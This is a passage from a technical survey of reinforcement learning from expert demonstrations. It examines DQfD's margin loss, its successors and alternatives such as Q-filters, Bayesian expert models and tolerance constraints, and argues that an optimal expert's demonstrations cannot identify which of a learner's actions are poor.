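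Earlier deep Q-networks clipped every reward to at most 1, so 25,000 points in the game Private Eye counted the same as 10. Hester and colleagues instead replaced each reward $r$ with $\text{sign}(r)\log(1+|r|)$, which turns 25,000 points into about 10.1 and 10 points into about 2.4. A margin of 0.8 is wide on this scale, since with their discount factor of 0.99, collecting the 25,000 points one step late reduces their discounted value by only about 0.1. The margin probably exceeded the true action gap in many recorded states, but Hester and colleagues didn't measure how much this distorted the Q-values.

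DQfD scored higher than the baseline in 41 of the 42 games during the first million steps, and the baseline took 83 million steps on average to catch up. This early lead is unsurprising because only DQfD had trained on expert demonstrations, but it would matter a great deal for a learner that trains on real equipment. DQfD also started with higher scores than the imitation learner in 31 games, although both had trained on the same recordings. Hester and colleagues attribute this to the temporal-difference loss, which helps the learner generalise from the demonstrations.

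Demonstrations made less difference to the best scores each method eventually reached. The table gives six examples. Each score is a method's average over its best stretch of three million steps.

| Game | Worst demonstration | Best demonstration | DQfD | Baseline | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,155 | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
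| Private Eye | 70,375 | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Breakout | 17 | 79 | 308 | 275 | 3.5 |
| Road Runner | 8,400 | 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 | 8,795 |
| Video Pinball | 8,409 | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

By this measure the baseline beat DQfD in 22 of the 42 games. Some of these differences are too small to mean much with four runs per game, but in Video Pinball the baseline scored five times as much. DQfD's large advantages came in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a learner without demonstrations rarely finds any reward, though DQfD still scored far below the expert there.

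Hester and colleagues report that DQfD learned to beat the best demonstration in 14 games, though their table puts it slightly below the best demonstration in one of these, Amidar (2,325 against 2,341). This shows that the margin loss did not limit the learner to the expert's level. It is weaker evidence that demonstrations help a learner surpass an expert, because the baseline beat the best demonstration in 12 games without seeing any demonstrations. Hero is the clearest case where combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning produced a score that neither the expert nor the baseline had reached.

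The imitation learner scored below the best demonstration in every game and above the worst in only seven. In most games it could not reproduce all of the expert's choices even on the recordings it had trained on. Hester and colleagues suggest that human players may use information that is missing from the four images the learner receives as input.

### Removing losses and using replay alone

Hester and colleagues tested which parts of DQfD mattered by removing the margin loss and the ten-step loss one at a time on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin loss, the learner started with much lower scores and improved more slowly, as we would expect from the example of the untried accelerator. Removing the ten-step loss lowered the initial scores nearly as much.

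They compared DQfD on the same two games with three other ways of using the recordings. Replay buffer spiking initially fills the replay buffer with demonstrations, which the learner's own steps later replace. Human experience replay keeps the demonstrations and mixes them into every batch. Neither includes a supervised loss (one that uses the expert's action as the correct answer), so the recordings affect the Q-values only through their rewards and transitions. The third method is essentially DQfD with cross-entropy in place of the margin loss.

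DQfD did best on both games, and the cross-entropy version did much better than the two replay-only methods. To make the comparison as fair as possible, the researchers gave all the methods prioritised replay and ten-step returns. But the replay-only methods also lacked pre-training, so this comparison alone can't show how much the supervised loss contributed. The run without the margin loss is better evidence because it kept the pre-training. However, both sets of results come from only two games, which the researchers chose because DQfD set records on them.

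### A larger system that did not need the margin loss

Pohlen and colleagues published a successor, Ape-X DQfD, in 2018. It used 128 copies of the learner to collect data in parallel and a discount factor of 0.999, so that rewards hundreds of steps away still counted. A version with a larger network matched or beat DQfD in 40 of the 42 games. Ape-X DQfD was also the first deep reinforcement learning algorithm to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

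Methods that used no demonstrations soon surpassed DQfD's median score from 2017. On a scale where random play is 0% and an average human is 100%, DQfD's median over the 42 games was 113%. Rainbow, which combined several improvements to the deep Q-network, reached 231%. Ape-X DQN, a parallel system, reached 421%, while Ape-X DQfD, which Pohlen and colleagues built on it, reached 339% with a network of the usual size. But Ape-X DQfD outperformed the average human in 39 games, compared with 31 for Ape-X DQN. Demonstrations again helped mainly in games where learners without them did badly.

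Pohlen and colleagues changed how the learner used the demonstrations. They dropped pre-training, made demonstrations a constant 25% of each batch, and applied the margin loss only to the expert's best episode in each game. They then tested the system on six games with parts of it removed. Removing the demonstrations severely reduced scores where rewards were sparse, but removing only the margin loss made no significant difference.

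They think this is most likely because the loss covered only one episode. The lack of pre-training could be another reason. In DQfD, the learner makes 750,000 updates before it can test an overvalued action, while a learner that plays from the start can try the action, see the poor result and lower its Q-value. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a learner can benefit from demonstrations without a rule that ranks the expert's action highest, if it can gather enough experience of its own.

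### Asking for demonstrations and phasing them out

*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) keeps the margin loss but changes when the learner receives demonstrations. The learner requests an action from the expert when its Q-values are more uncertain than in most of the states it recently visited, and the margin loss applies to the expert's answers. On four tasks, this learner progressed faster than learners that received the same number of demonstrations passively.

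In *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) instead reduced the share of demonstrations in each batch to zero as training went on. In a simulated moon-landing task with good demonstrations, the learner's scores dipped briefly as the demonstrations ran out, then rose well above the expert's. Removing the demonstrations immediately after pre-training didn't work because the learner still needed them.

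They also tested the method in the video game Minecraft, on a task that ends when the learner has collected 64 units of wood. Their learner averaged 62 units, and DQfD averaged 49. Maps of which parts of the image influenced each network suggested that DQfD was responding to blocks unrelated to trees. Skrynnik and colleagues attribute this overfitting to the margin loss. But their method removes the recordings altogether, including the temporal-difference losses computed on them, so the comparison doesn't show that the margin loss alone was responsible.

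### Mixing in demonstrations without a margin

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), Ball, Smith and colleagues dropped both the pre-training and the supervised loss. Their algorithm, reinforcement learning with prior data (RLPD), draws half of each batch from existing recordings and half from the learner's own experience. It treats both halves the same way, so the recordings can come from an expert or from a poor policy, as long as they include rewards.

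RLPD still has to deal with arbitrary values for untried actions, and it does this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. No Q-values, including those of untried actions, can then exceed a limit set by the weights of the final layer. Unlike the margin loss, this does not rank the expert's action above the others. Accelerating in state B might still have the highest Q-value, in which case the learner would try it and learn from the result, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so in a real car.

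The limit matters most when there are few recordings. Ball and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to spin a pen, open a door and move a ball, using only 22 human demonstrations. RLPD beat earlier methods on these tasks, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of them. Filling the replay buffer with recordings at the start worked less well than drawing half of every batch from them. This matches the poor results of replay buffer spiking in 2017 and suggests that replay-only methods failed then partly because of how they sampled the recordings and handled untried actions.

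The kind of task also matters, because RLPD was designed for continuous actions, such as the torques in a robot's joints, while the margin loss takes a maximum over a list of possible actions. Hester and colleagues had already noted that continuous actions would require replacing this classification loss with a regression loss, which penalises distance from the expert's action.

*SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm and accepts demonstrations as prior data. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) treats RLPD as the previous state of the art and criticises it for sampling recordings at random, regardless of how useful each step is. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) brings back a long training phase before interaction, making a million updates on existing data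 with RLPD's learning method rather than a margin loss.

Researchers still use supervised losses alongside rewards, often in other forms. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) uses the cross-entropy method of Fujii and colleagues as a baseline. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning on physical robots, adds an imitation loss to keep training stable. The same loss also improved a competing method, but that method still performed worse.

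Some later applications still use the margin loss itself. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) uses DQfD's version to train five simulated drones to defend an airport against an intruder. The 2025 driving study, in which an agent learns from a rule-based controller, also uses it, eight years after DQfD. These examples don't show how common the loss still is.

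## The assumption that the demonstrated action is best

The margin loss ranks the recorded action first in a state, whatever that action was. *Pretrain Soft Q-Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes DQfD as assuming that its experts are globally optimal, so that no other policy could achieve a higher return. The constraint also assumes that the demonstrated action's value exceeds every alternative's by at least the margin, and that the learner can observe whatever the expert was responding to.

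The assumption fails when a nervous driver brakes at green lights. Driving on would have been better, but training on the recording still requires braking to have the highest Q-value.

The margin can distort Q-values even when the expert acts optimally. Suppose a driver reaches two identical toll booths with no queue at either, and out of habit takes the left one in seven recordings and the right one in three. Each recording of the left booth pushes its Q-value up relative to the other, and each recording of the right booth does the reverse. Without any reward data, the net push to the left continues until the left booth leads by the full margin of 0.8. The learner's choice of booth does no harm, but the two Q-values should be equal.

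An expert can also choose perfectly every time and still mislead a learner that perceives less. Suppose a driver often passes a junction where, one time in ten, an ambulance is about to cross. The driver brakes on hearing the siren and otherwise drives on. The learner has a camera but no microphone, so it sees the same state whether or not an ambulance is coming. Braking always earns 0, while driving on earns 1 without an ambulance and −20 with one. Driving on therefore earns the learner 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, so it should always brake. But the driver drives on in nine recordings out of ten, so the margin loss trains the learner to drive on too.

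In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) showed the human demonstrator in their robot simulations a rendering of the same observations that the learner received, to keep the demonstrator from relying on information the learner lacked. Ordinary recordings of people at work are rarely made with this precaution. Hester and colleagues suspected that their Atari players relied on information missing from the learner's input.

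### When the expert makes a mistake

How much damage a mistaken demonstration does depends on the weight of the margin loss. Take a state where the demonstrated action is truly worth 0.5 and an alternative is worth 1.0. Let $x$ and $y$ be the learner's Q-values for them. As in the earlier example with an optimal expert, the learner has enough reward data to know both true values. With a margin of 0.8 and a weight $w$ on the margin loss, it minimises

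$$(x-0.5)^2 + (y-1.0)^2 + w\,\max\{0,\; 0.8-(x-y)\}.$$

While the margin is unmet, the slopes are zero when $2(x-0.5) = w$ and $2(y-1.0) = -w$. The demonstrated action's value therefore rises by $w/2$ and the alternative's falls by $w/2$, which gives

$$x-y = w-0.5$$

until the gap reaches 0.8 at $w = 1.3$. Larger weights change nothing further.

| Weight $w$ | Demonstrated action | Alternative | Gap | Greedy choice |
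|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | Alternative (correct) |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.875 | −0.25 | Alternative (correct) |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | Tie |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Demonstrated (wrong) |
| 1.3 or more | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.80 | Demonstrated (wrong) |

Once the loss weight passes 0.5, the learner copies the mistake, even though its reward data were perfect. At a weight of 1, the two values have swapped. More reward data would help if they added to the weight of the squared errors. If each squared error had a weight of 4, for example, the greedy choice would be wrong only once the loss weight exceeded 2. But if the learner had never tried the alternative, no reward data would keep $y$ from falling, and even a small loss weight would eventually push it below $x$.

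Slack variables do not solve this problem, because the size of the slack doesn't show whether the expert was wrong. In the example, the mistaken demonstration has no slack when the weight is 1.3. A correct demonstration with true values of 1.00 and 0.95 has a slack of 0.55 when the weight is 0.2. The slack measures how far the demonstration conflicts with the rewards, given how much the designer has decided each should count.

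### APID's experiments with good and bad experts

Kim and colleagues designed APID to cope with few or inaccurate demonstrations, and tested it mainly on a simulated car that starts at 2 metres per second and has to reach and hold 7 metres per second. The learner sees the current and target speeds and the positions of the two pedals. It can press or release either pedal slightly or do nothing, and its reward is −10 times the error in speed. The expert calculates the best speed from the car's dynamics. The researchers added random noise to these dynamics and averaged the results over ten runs.

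One experiment compared APID with least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which learns from rewards alone, and with supervised learning, which only copies the expert. At each iteration, APID and LSPI received 500 more steps of reward data, collected by acting at random. With 15 demonstrations from an optimal expert, APID did best. LSPI was worse on average and varied far more between runs, especially early on. The supervised learner came last because 15 examples were too few.

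The second test used 100 demonstrations, but with probability 0.5 the expert gave a random action instead of the optimal one. APID and LSPI both performed well, and the supervised learner did not. Because LSPI performed well without using the expert's choices as guidance, the test shows that rewards can outweigh poor demonstrations, but it is weaker evidence that such demonstrations are useful.

The comparison with DAgger, an algorithm that collects more expert demonstrations as it learns, needed episodes of 100 steps instead of 1,000. Both APID and DAgger received 100 new expert examples per iteration. When a quarter of the expert's actions were random, DAgger's performance diverged, and APID learned a better policy than DAgger or LSPI. With an optimal expert, APID and DAgger performed about equally well.

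In these experiments, APID never had to work out how reliable its expert was, because the researchers set $\alpha/m$, the weight on each recording, to 1 when the expert was optimal and to 0.01 otherwise. The results are therefore only weak evidence that APID can tell good demonstrations from bad ones. The car's rewards are on a different scale from the example above, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but a hundredfold cut greatly reduces the influence of every recording, including the correct ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that model selection might choose such parameters automatically.

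The kind of mistake also matters. If the random actions were spread evenly over all five options, an expert who acted randomly half the time still chose the best action 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Errors like these largely cancel out across similar states. The experiments did not cover errors that repeat in every recording and so do not cancel out, such as a driver always braking too late.

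Kim and colleagues also tested APID on a small wheeled robot that had to steer past two boxes and a couch into a hallway. They did not assume that its one demonstration was optimal, but they still set the initial weight on each recording at 0.9 and lowered it as the robot gathered data. After 11 iterations and about 18 minutes of training, the robot reached the goal in 36.1 seconds on average, against 35.9 for the demonstration. LSPI and the supervised learner never reached it. LSPI wasted time exploring irrelevant areas, and the supervised learner kept running into the couch. One decent demonstration was valuable here, mostly because it showed the robot where to explore.

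### Imitating only where the demonstrated action has the higher Q-value

Nair and colleagues tried to decide separately for each recording whether to imitate it. Their simulated robot arm has continuous actions, so an actor network chooses the action and a critic network estimates its Q-value. An imitation loss pulls the actor's output $\pi(s_i)$ towards the demonstrated action $a_i$, but only where the critic gives the demonstrated action the higher value:

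$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \|\pi(s_i)-a_i\|^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

The last factor, the Q-filter, is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it does not. In the example of the mistaken expert, suppose the actor already chooses the alternative and the critic has both values right. The demonstrated action's value of 0.5 is lower than the alternative's 1.0, so the filter removes the recording from the imitation loss. No one has to set a weight for the expert's overall reliability, and the other recordings keep their full influence.

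With 100 human demonstrations, the full method stacked three blocks in 99% of trials, compared with 1% for pure imitation and none for the same reinforcement learning method without demonstrations. The demonstrators sometimes dropped blocks. In another task, sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, but the method learned faster than the version without demonstrations.

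The filter's contribution is harder to judge. Learning to stack three blocks was slower without it, but the results on taller towers were mixed. Nair and colleagues suggest that those tasks depended less on the demonstrations because the learner received a reward for each block it placed. They also ran each method only twice for four and five blocks, and once for six. And the filter was not tested on the worst recordings. The researchers had already discarded more than half of the stacking demonstrations because the demonstrator knocked the tower down while letting go of a block, and the learner never received any information about those failures.

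Nair and colleagues argue that DQfD's margin loss, which has no such filter, can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. The calculation above shows how this could happen in a single state. But DQfD surpassed its demonstrator in several of the Atari games that Hester and colleagues tested, so this isn't a general limit.

A Q-filter depends on the critic's accuracy, which is lowest at the start of training. In the earlier example, the learner had never tried accelerating in state B but gave it a Q-value of 8.0, against 2.0 for the expert's braking. The margin loss corrects this error. A Q-filter would treat the braking as a mistake and switch off the imitation loss in state B, where the learner needs it. The learner could then discover the error only by trying to accelerate.

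Later results suggest this is a practical problem. In an experiment in *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), a Q-filter always gave worse results than a gradually decreasing imitation weight. The researchers blamed early errors in the critic and the filter's abrupt switching. *SCAPE* (2021), a study of robots learning to control their stiffness, uses the filter but warns that its on-off behaviour tends to make updates oscillate, which keeps the policy from settling. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance, so the filter drops a demonstration only if the actor's choice looks significantly better. This keeps more correct demonstrations when the critic is slightly wrong, but it also keeps more bad ones.

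Other methods change what the learner compares. Ning and Huang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Supervision from Noisy Demonstrations*, use the rewards in the recording. They add up the discounted rewards that followed a demonstrated action and imitate it only if the total is at least the learner's estimate of what its own policy would earn from that state. Early estimates are usually low, so the learner imitates nearly everything at first and becomes more selective as it improves. The method cannot work without recorded rewards, and the total also depends on everything the expert did afterwards. If a driver brakes correctly and then hits a wall ten seconds later, the learner may discard the braking as well. (Ning and Huang contrast their approach with Normalized Actor-Critic, which normalises the Q-values instead of judging each recording.)

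Zhang and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the expert's total reward is at least as high as the current learner's. They adjust the Q-values only when these imply that the expert earns less than the learner, so an expert's mistake need not rank above every alternative action. On four Atari games, DQfD learned very quickly during pre-training, but their method improved more afterwards. The comparison may have disadvantaged DQfD, because it normally uses rewards and the recordings contained none.

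Two studies from 2025 used deliberately poor demonstrations. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* replaced half of the data for a drawer-opening task with the actions of a random policy. Pure imitation failed, while TD3+BC, which combines imitation with learned Q-values, still found a good policy. The paper's own method, which builds on such a policy, reached the same rewards with this data as with data from a noisy version of the expert. The test covered only one task, and random actions are again an easy kind of error to handle because they do not consistently favour any wrong choice.

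In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, two slow vehicles box in the learner's car. A rule-based controller escapes by dropping back and overtaking through the gap behind the car in the next lane. A learner exploring alone seldom discovers this because slowing down and changing lanes lower its reward before overtaking raises it. The study reports that the learner drove better with the controller's help, even though the controller was not optimal. The controller acted as a soft constraint on the learner's policy early in training and supplied extra samples for the replay buffer, which encouraged the learner to slow down and change lanes more often.

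None of the filters lets the teacher express anything new. The recording still contains states, actions and sometimes rewards, and the learner's estimates determine whether a demonstrated action is ignored. A teacher who remembers making a mistake in the third minute of a recording can report it only by deleting that part, as Nair and colleagues did with their fallen towers.

### Trusting the expert less as experience accumulates

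Che, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations*, object that Q-values are often unreliable and change too frequently to judge an expert. Their method instead asks how uncertain the learner's estimate is. It begins with an explicit model of the expert's mistakes:

$$\pi_E(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\eta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

The model assumes that the expert usually chooses good actions but sometimes worse ones, and the positive number $\eta$ determines how reliable the expert is. With $\eta = 3$, an expert choosing between actions worth 0.5 and 1.0 would take the worse one about 18% of the time. An expert at two identical toll booths would choose each half the time, so the model doesn't require a gap between equally good actions. The model also implies that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, which is plausible for a competent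 person but wrong for an expert with a dangerous habit.

After each ordinary update from rewards, the learner corrects its Q-values towards the expert's choice:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,W\,\big(\mathbb{1}[a=a_E] - p(a)\big)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the expert model gives to action $a$ under the current Q-values, and $W$ is the variance of the learner's estimate, which measures its uncertainty. The correction is the cross-entropy update scaled by $W$. In the example of the mistaken demonstration, if the Q-values are already at their true levels of 0.5 and 1.0 and $W$ is 0.1 for both actions, one correction brings both values to about 0.75. The practical version of the algorithm approximates $W$ with a quantity that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of visits. After a hundred times as many visits, the same correction changes each value by about 0.002.

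Che and colleagues tested this on a chain of 50 steps, where the learner moves left or right at each step. Every move right gives a reward of −0.0002, and moving right every time leads to either a treasure with a reward of 1 or a bomb with a reward of −1. In the recorded demonstration, the expert always moves right. When there was a treasure, DQfD and the Bayesian method both found it much faster than a learner without an expert loss. When there was a bomb, DQfD failed badly. The Bayesian method learned to avoid the bomb, but the misleading demonstration slowed its learning.

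The chain also shows that an expert's error has a larger effect when action gaps are small. At every step before the last, going right barely lowers the return if the learner turns back in time, so even a tiny weight on the margin loss makes going right the greedy choice. The margin loss can therefore lead the learner almost all the way to the bomb before the large penalty directly counteracts it.

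The Atari results were less decisive. Each method learned from one human recording per game and was run three times. The Bayesian method scored highest in four of six games, but the spread between runs was often larger than the difference between methods. In Breakout it scored 354 against DQfD's 291. This advantage appeared mainly late in training, which would fit an expert influence that fades as the learner gains experience. In Ms. Pac-Man it averaged 3,550, below DQfD at 4,927 and the baseline without an expert loss at 3,628.

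The expert model extracts more from a recording than the margin loss does, because it treats the action as uncertain evidence about $Q^*$. But $\eta$ describes the expert in general, and $W$ depends on how much the learner has practised. If the expert knows that a particular turn was wrong, neither can represent that. The learner has to gather enough rewards by itself to outweigh the recording.

### A tolerance around the expert's behaviour

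A designer who expects the best policy to resemble the expert's without matching it can also permit a certain distance between them. Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, measure this distance by comparing how often the learner and the expert visit each state and take each action there. The learner maximises its reward subject to

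$$\mathbb{D}\big[\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E\big] \le d,$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ describe those frequencies, $\mathbb{D}$ is the distance between them and $d$ is the tolerance.

A constraint on the learner's distance from the expert's action has a different effect from a penalty on that distance. Suppose the best throttle setting is 1.0, the expert uses 0.6, and the learner chooses the setting $x$ that minimizes $(x-1.0)^2$. Adding a penalty of $(x-0.6)^2$ moves the minimum to 0.8, and more experience does not change that. If the learner may instead choose any setting within 0.5 of the expert's, it can reach 1.0, because the expert has no effect on its choice within that range. The margin loss can also have no effect, but only when the learner ranks the expert's action first.

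Jing and colleagues prove that some finite tolerance always includes the optimal policy. Their proof doesn't establish how large the tolerance must be, and how far an expert was from optimal can't be determined from a demonstration, so they start with a small tolerance and enlarge it by a fixed percentage at each update. When they kept the tolerance constant in tests on a simulated running robot, a large value made the demonstrations almost irrelevant and a very small one reduced the final score.

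The researchers tested their method on six simulated control tasks with rare rewards, using a single demonstration from a partly trained policy. On the hardest task, a four-legged robot called Ant, the demonstration scored 1,942 and their method averaged 2,646. Four other methods that combined the demonstration with rewards all scored below zero. The advantage was much smaller on simple tasks. Their method also outperformed two competing methods when the demonstration came from a fully trained expert, so some of its advantage came from using good demonstrations more effectively.

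The tolerance applies to the expert's behaviour as a whole. A designer who distrusts the expert can widen it, but this gives the learner as much extra freedom to depart from the expert's good decisions as from the bad ones. A teacher cannot use the tolerance to mark a single action as a mistake.

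## Why demonstrations cannot tell the learner which of its actions were poor

A teacher can report a mistake in a demonstration only by deleting it. The learner's mistakes are harder to report because its actions do not appear in the demonstration. A learner may still be able to work out from demonstrations that one of its actions was poor, and several researchers have shown ways to do something close to this.

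### What counts as negative feedback

Negative feedback is a teacher's signal that an action the learner took in a particular state was poor, meaning that the teacher judged it to be worth much less than the best action available. The signal must depend on the action, so the teacher would not have given it if the learner had done something better in the same state.

Knox and colleagues' instructions to their student teachers fit this definition closely. Students were to respond shortly after an action, and never to one they only expected. Pressing neither key meant that the recent behaviour was neutral. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) likewise separates feedback from guidance, which concerns what the learner should do next. It treats demonstrations as guidance because they point to a region worth exploring.

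A low environment reward is not negative feedback. A car may lose a little reward whenever it brakes, because it arrives later, even when braking is the best action. It may also earn reward for accelerating until the step before a crash.

A low Q-value for an undemonstrated action is the learner's own estimate, so it isn't negative feedback either. After the six updates in the driving example, steering left and accelerating each had a Q-value of 1.8, although no teacher had criticised either action.

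A recorded failure comes closer to identifying poor actions, but a log that ends in a crash doesn't show which action caused the crash. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (2018) labels a step a "negative demonstration" if it leads to a state from which failure is unavoidable within a set number of further steps. Immediately after a failed episode, the method can confidently give this label only to the last step, though a teacher might know that the fatal decision came much earlier.

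### The argument

Suppose a teacher wants to tell the learner that accelerating towards the obstacle was poor, but can only supply demonstrations. A demonstration pairs a state with the expert's action, so it cannot also record the learner's action or mark it as poor. The teacher can only demonstrate a different action in that state.

Experts usually make these recordings without regard to what the learner does, so a learner that accelerates towards obstacles receives the same recordings as one that never does. Knox and colleagues note that most systems do not show teachers the learned policy during teaching, which may lead to poorly targeted demonstrations. In their hill-climbing task, policies learned from students' demonstrations consistently performed much worse than the students' own driving, and the students could not see this as they taught. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback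 for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls demonstrations "absolute" compared with corrections, and notes that they usually cover much more than a few steps. If an expert demonstrates in states where the learner went wrong, the demonstrations become corrections, which a later section covers.

The margin loss also treats all undemonstrated actions alike, apart from their current Q-values. At the start of the driving example, steering left had a Q-value of 2.3 and accelerating had 1.9. Swapping these values would leave the loss at 1.1. A designer could set a wider margin for accelerating, but would need to know already that it is dangerous.

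The loss has a term for each recorded state but not for any other state. If the learner swerves onto a verge where the expert never drove, no term applies directly to the states it reaches there.

Together these points imply that the expert cannot single out one of the learner's actions as poor. Knox and colleagues, who do not make this claim, expected demonstration to teach better than criticism because a demonstrator supplies actions, while a critic can respond only to the one action the learner chose.

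### Exchanging the crash and the harmless turn

We can use the driving example to prove that a learner cannot tell the crash from the harmless turn using only an optimal expert's recordings. Suppose the first row below gives the true optimal Q-values. If we swap the rewards and next states of steering left and accelerating in this one state, the optimal Q-values become those in the second row.

| | Brake | Steer left | Steer right | Accelerate |
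|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −20 |
| After the exchange | 3.0 | −20 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Braking is still the best action and still worth 3.0. The Bellman optimality equation passes back only the value of the best action in a state, so the optimal Q-values in all other states stay the same. An expert who always takes the best action therefore drives as before. This expert never steers left or accelerates in this state, so the recordings contain the same states and actions, and the same rewards if somebody logged them.

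The margin loss depends only on the recordings and the learner's Q-values, so two learners that start with the same Q-values, one in each version of the world, will make the same updates from it. Both end with 1.8 for steering left and 1.8 for accelerating. More recordings from this expert don't help, because they would also be the same in both versions. A different loss doesn't help either, because any method that uses only these recordings produces the same ranking in both versions, and a ranking that is correct in one is wrong in the other.

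The proof assumes that the expert never errs and that, as far as the learner knows, either version could be the real one. Without these assumptions, the learner may be able to tell the two apart.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version for learners that infer a reward function from behaviour. If two reward functions induce the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Suppose the learner knows everything an optimal expert would do in every state, including which actions tie for best. A reward function $R'$ is consistent with this behaviour if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state such that

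$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ is one of the expert's best actions. $\Psi(s)$ is the optimal value of the state under $R'$. Every other action has to fall short of it, but the condition places no limit on how far. In the driving example, accelerating could be worth 2.9 or −1,000.

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) come closest to stating the limitation in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. They study bandits, decision problems with a single state, where an optimal demonstration reveals that the other actions are suboptimal but nothing else about their rewards.

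This ambiguity is often harmless. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a learner doesn't need to identify the true reward function if every candidate leads to the same outcome. For example, a learner that always brakes in this state doesn't need to know how the other actions rank.

The ranking matters when the learner sometimes fails to take the best action. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. Methods such as DAgger count every disagreement with the expert equally. If the expert would go straight after going off the cliff, a learner that drives off immediately can easily imitate the expert from then on. Such a method may therefore select this policy over one that stays on the road but makes many small steering errors.

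Ross and Bagnell solve this by adding information about costs. Their algorithm interrupts the learner at a random moment, tries an action, and then has the expert take over for the rest of the episode. The cost that follows becomes part of the training data, so an action that makes a fall inevitable receives a high cost. This distinguishes small errors from fatal ones, using information that the expert's choice of action alone would not have provided.

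### The margin loss does lower other actions

One objection is that the margin loss already penalizes the learner's bad choices. In the driving example, the learner would have steered left but the expert braked, so the loss lowered the Q-value of steering left by 0.5. This looks much like criticism of the learner's intended action.

However, the size of the reduction depends on the learner's initial estimate. If the learner had begun with 1.9 for steering left and 2.3 for accelerating, the same six updates would have lowered accelerating by 0.5 and steering left by 0.1. The crash would be no worse than before, but its Q-value would have fallen five times as far. Broader penalties on undemonstrated actions, which the next section covers, are also applied without evidence about which of those actions are bad.

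### Rewards can expose a poor action

Learners in RLED also train on rewards. If accelerating causes a crash with a reward of −20, the temporal-difference loss will sharply lower the Q-value of accelerating. In DQfD, Hester and colleagues use only this loss to evaluate the learner's own steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* also argues that logged rewards let a learner detect poor behaviour in the demonstrations.

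Rewards can show that an action was poor, but they come from the environment, so the learner may have to crash before it receives one. Rewards logged with the demonstrations remove this need only if the expert has already made the same mistake. An optimal expert makes no mistakes, so its log can't show which of the actions it didn't take are poor.

Relying on rewards fails when they are missing or wrong. Suppose a designer rewards a delivery car for speed but forgets to penalise tailgating. The temporal-difference loss will then raise the value of tailgating. A passenger may see the problem, but if they can only provide demonstrations, the best they can do is record more examples of careful driving. These may raise the value of keeping a safe distance in the recorded states, but the learner can't tell from them whether tailgating is worse than, say, moving into a slower lane.

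### With two actions, choosing one rejects the other

If a car can only brake or accelerate, an optimal expert who brakes shows that accelerating is no better than braking. The exchange proof needs two undemonstrated actions, so it does not apply here. The pole-balancing task that Knox and colleagues used also had only two actions, moving the cart left or right.

This objection is correct, but the recording still doesn't show how much worse the rejected action is. Accelerating might be worth 0.05 less than braking or 23 less, and the expert would brake in both cases. A critic can express such differences, as in the pilot study, where pressing a key faster counted as stronger reward or punishment.

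*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that an optimal expert's choice between two actions may reveal nothing about the reward function, even to a learner that knows the expert is optimal. In some problems with one state, two actions and an arbitrarily large set of possible reward functions, the expert behaves the same way under every reward function in the set.

### An expert's errors can rank the alternatives

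Experts who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more than experts who never do. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the expert chooses among them using the softmax rule that Che and colleagues used, with $\eta = 1$. The probabilities of the three actions are then proportional to $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$.

| True value | Probability | Expected choices in 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.665 | 665 |
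| 1 | 0.245 | 245 |
| 0 | 0.090 | 90 |

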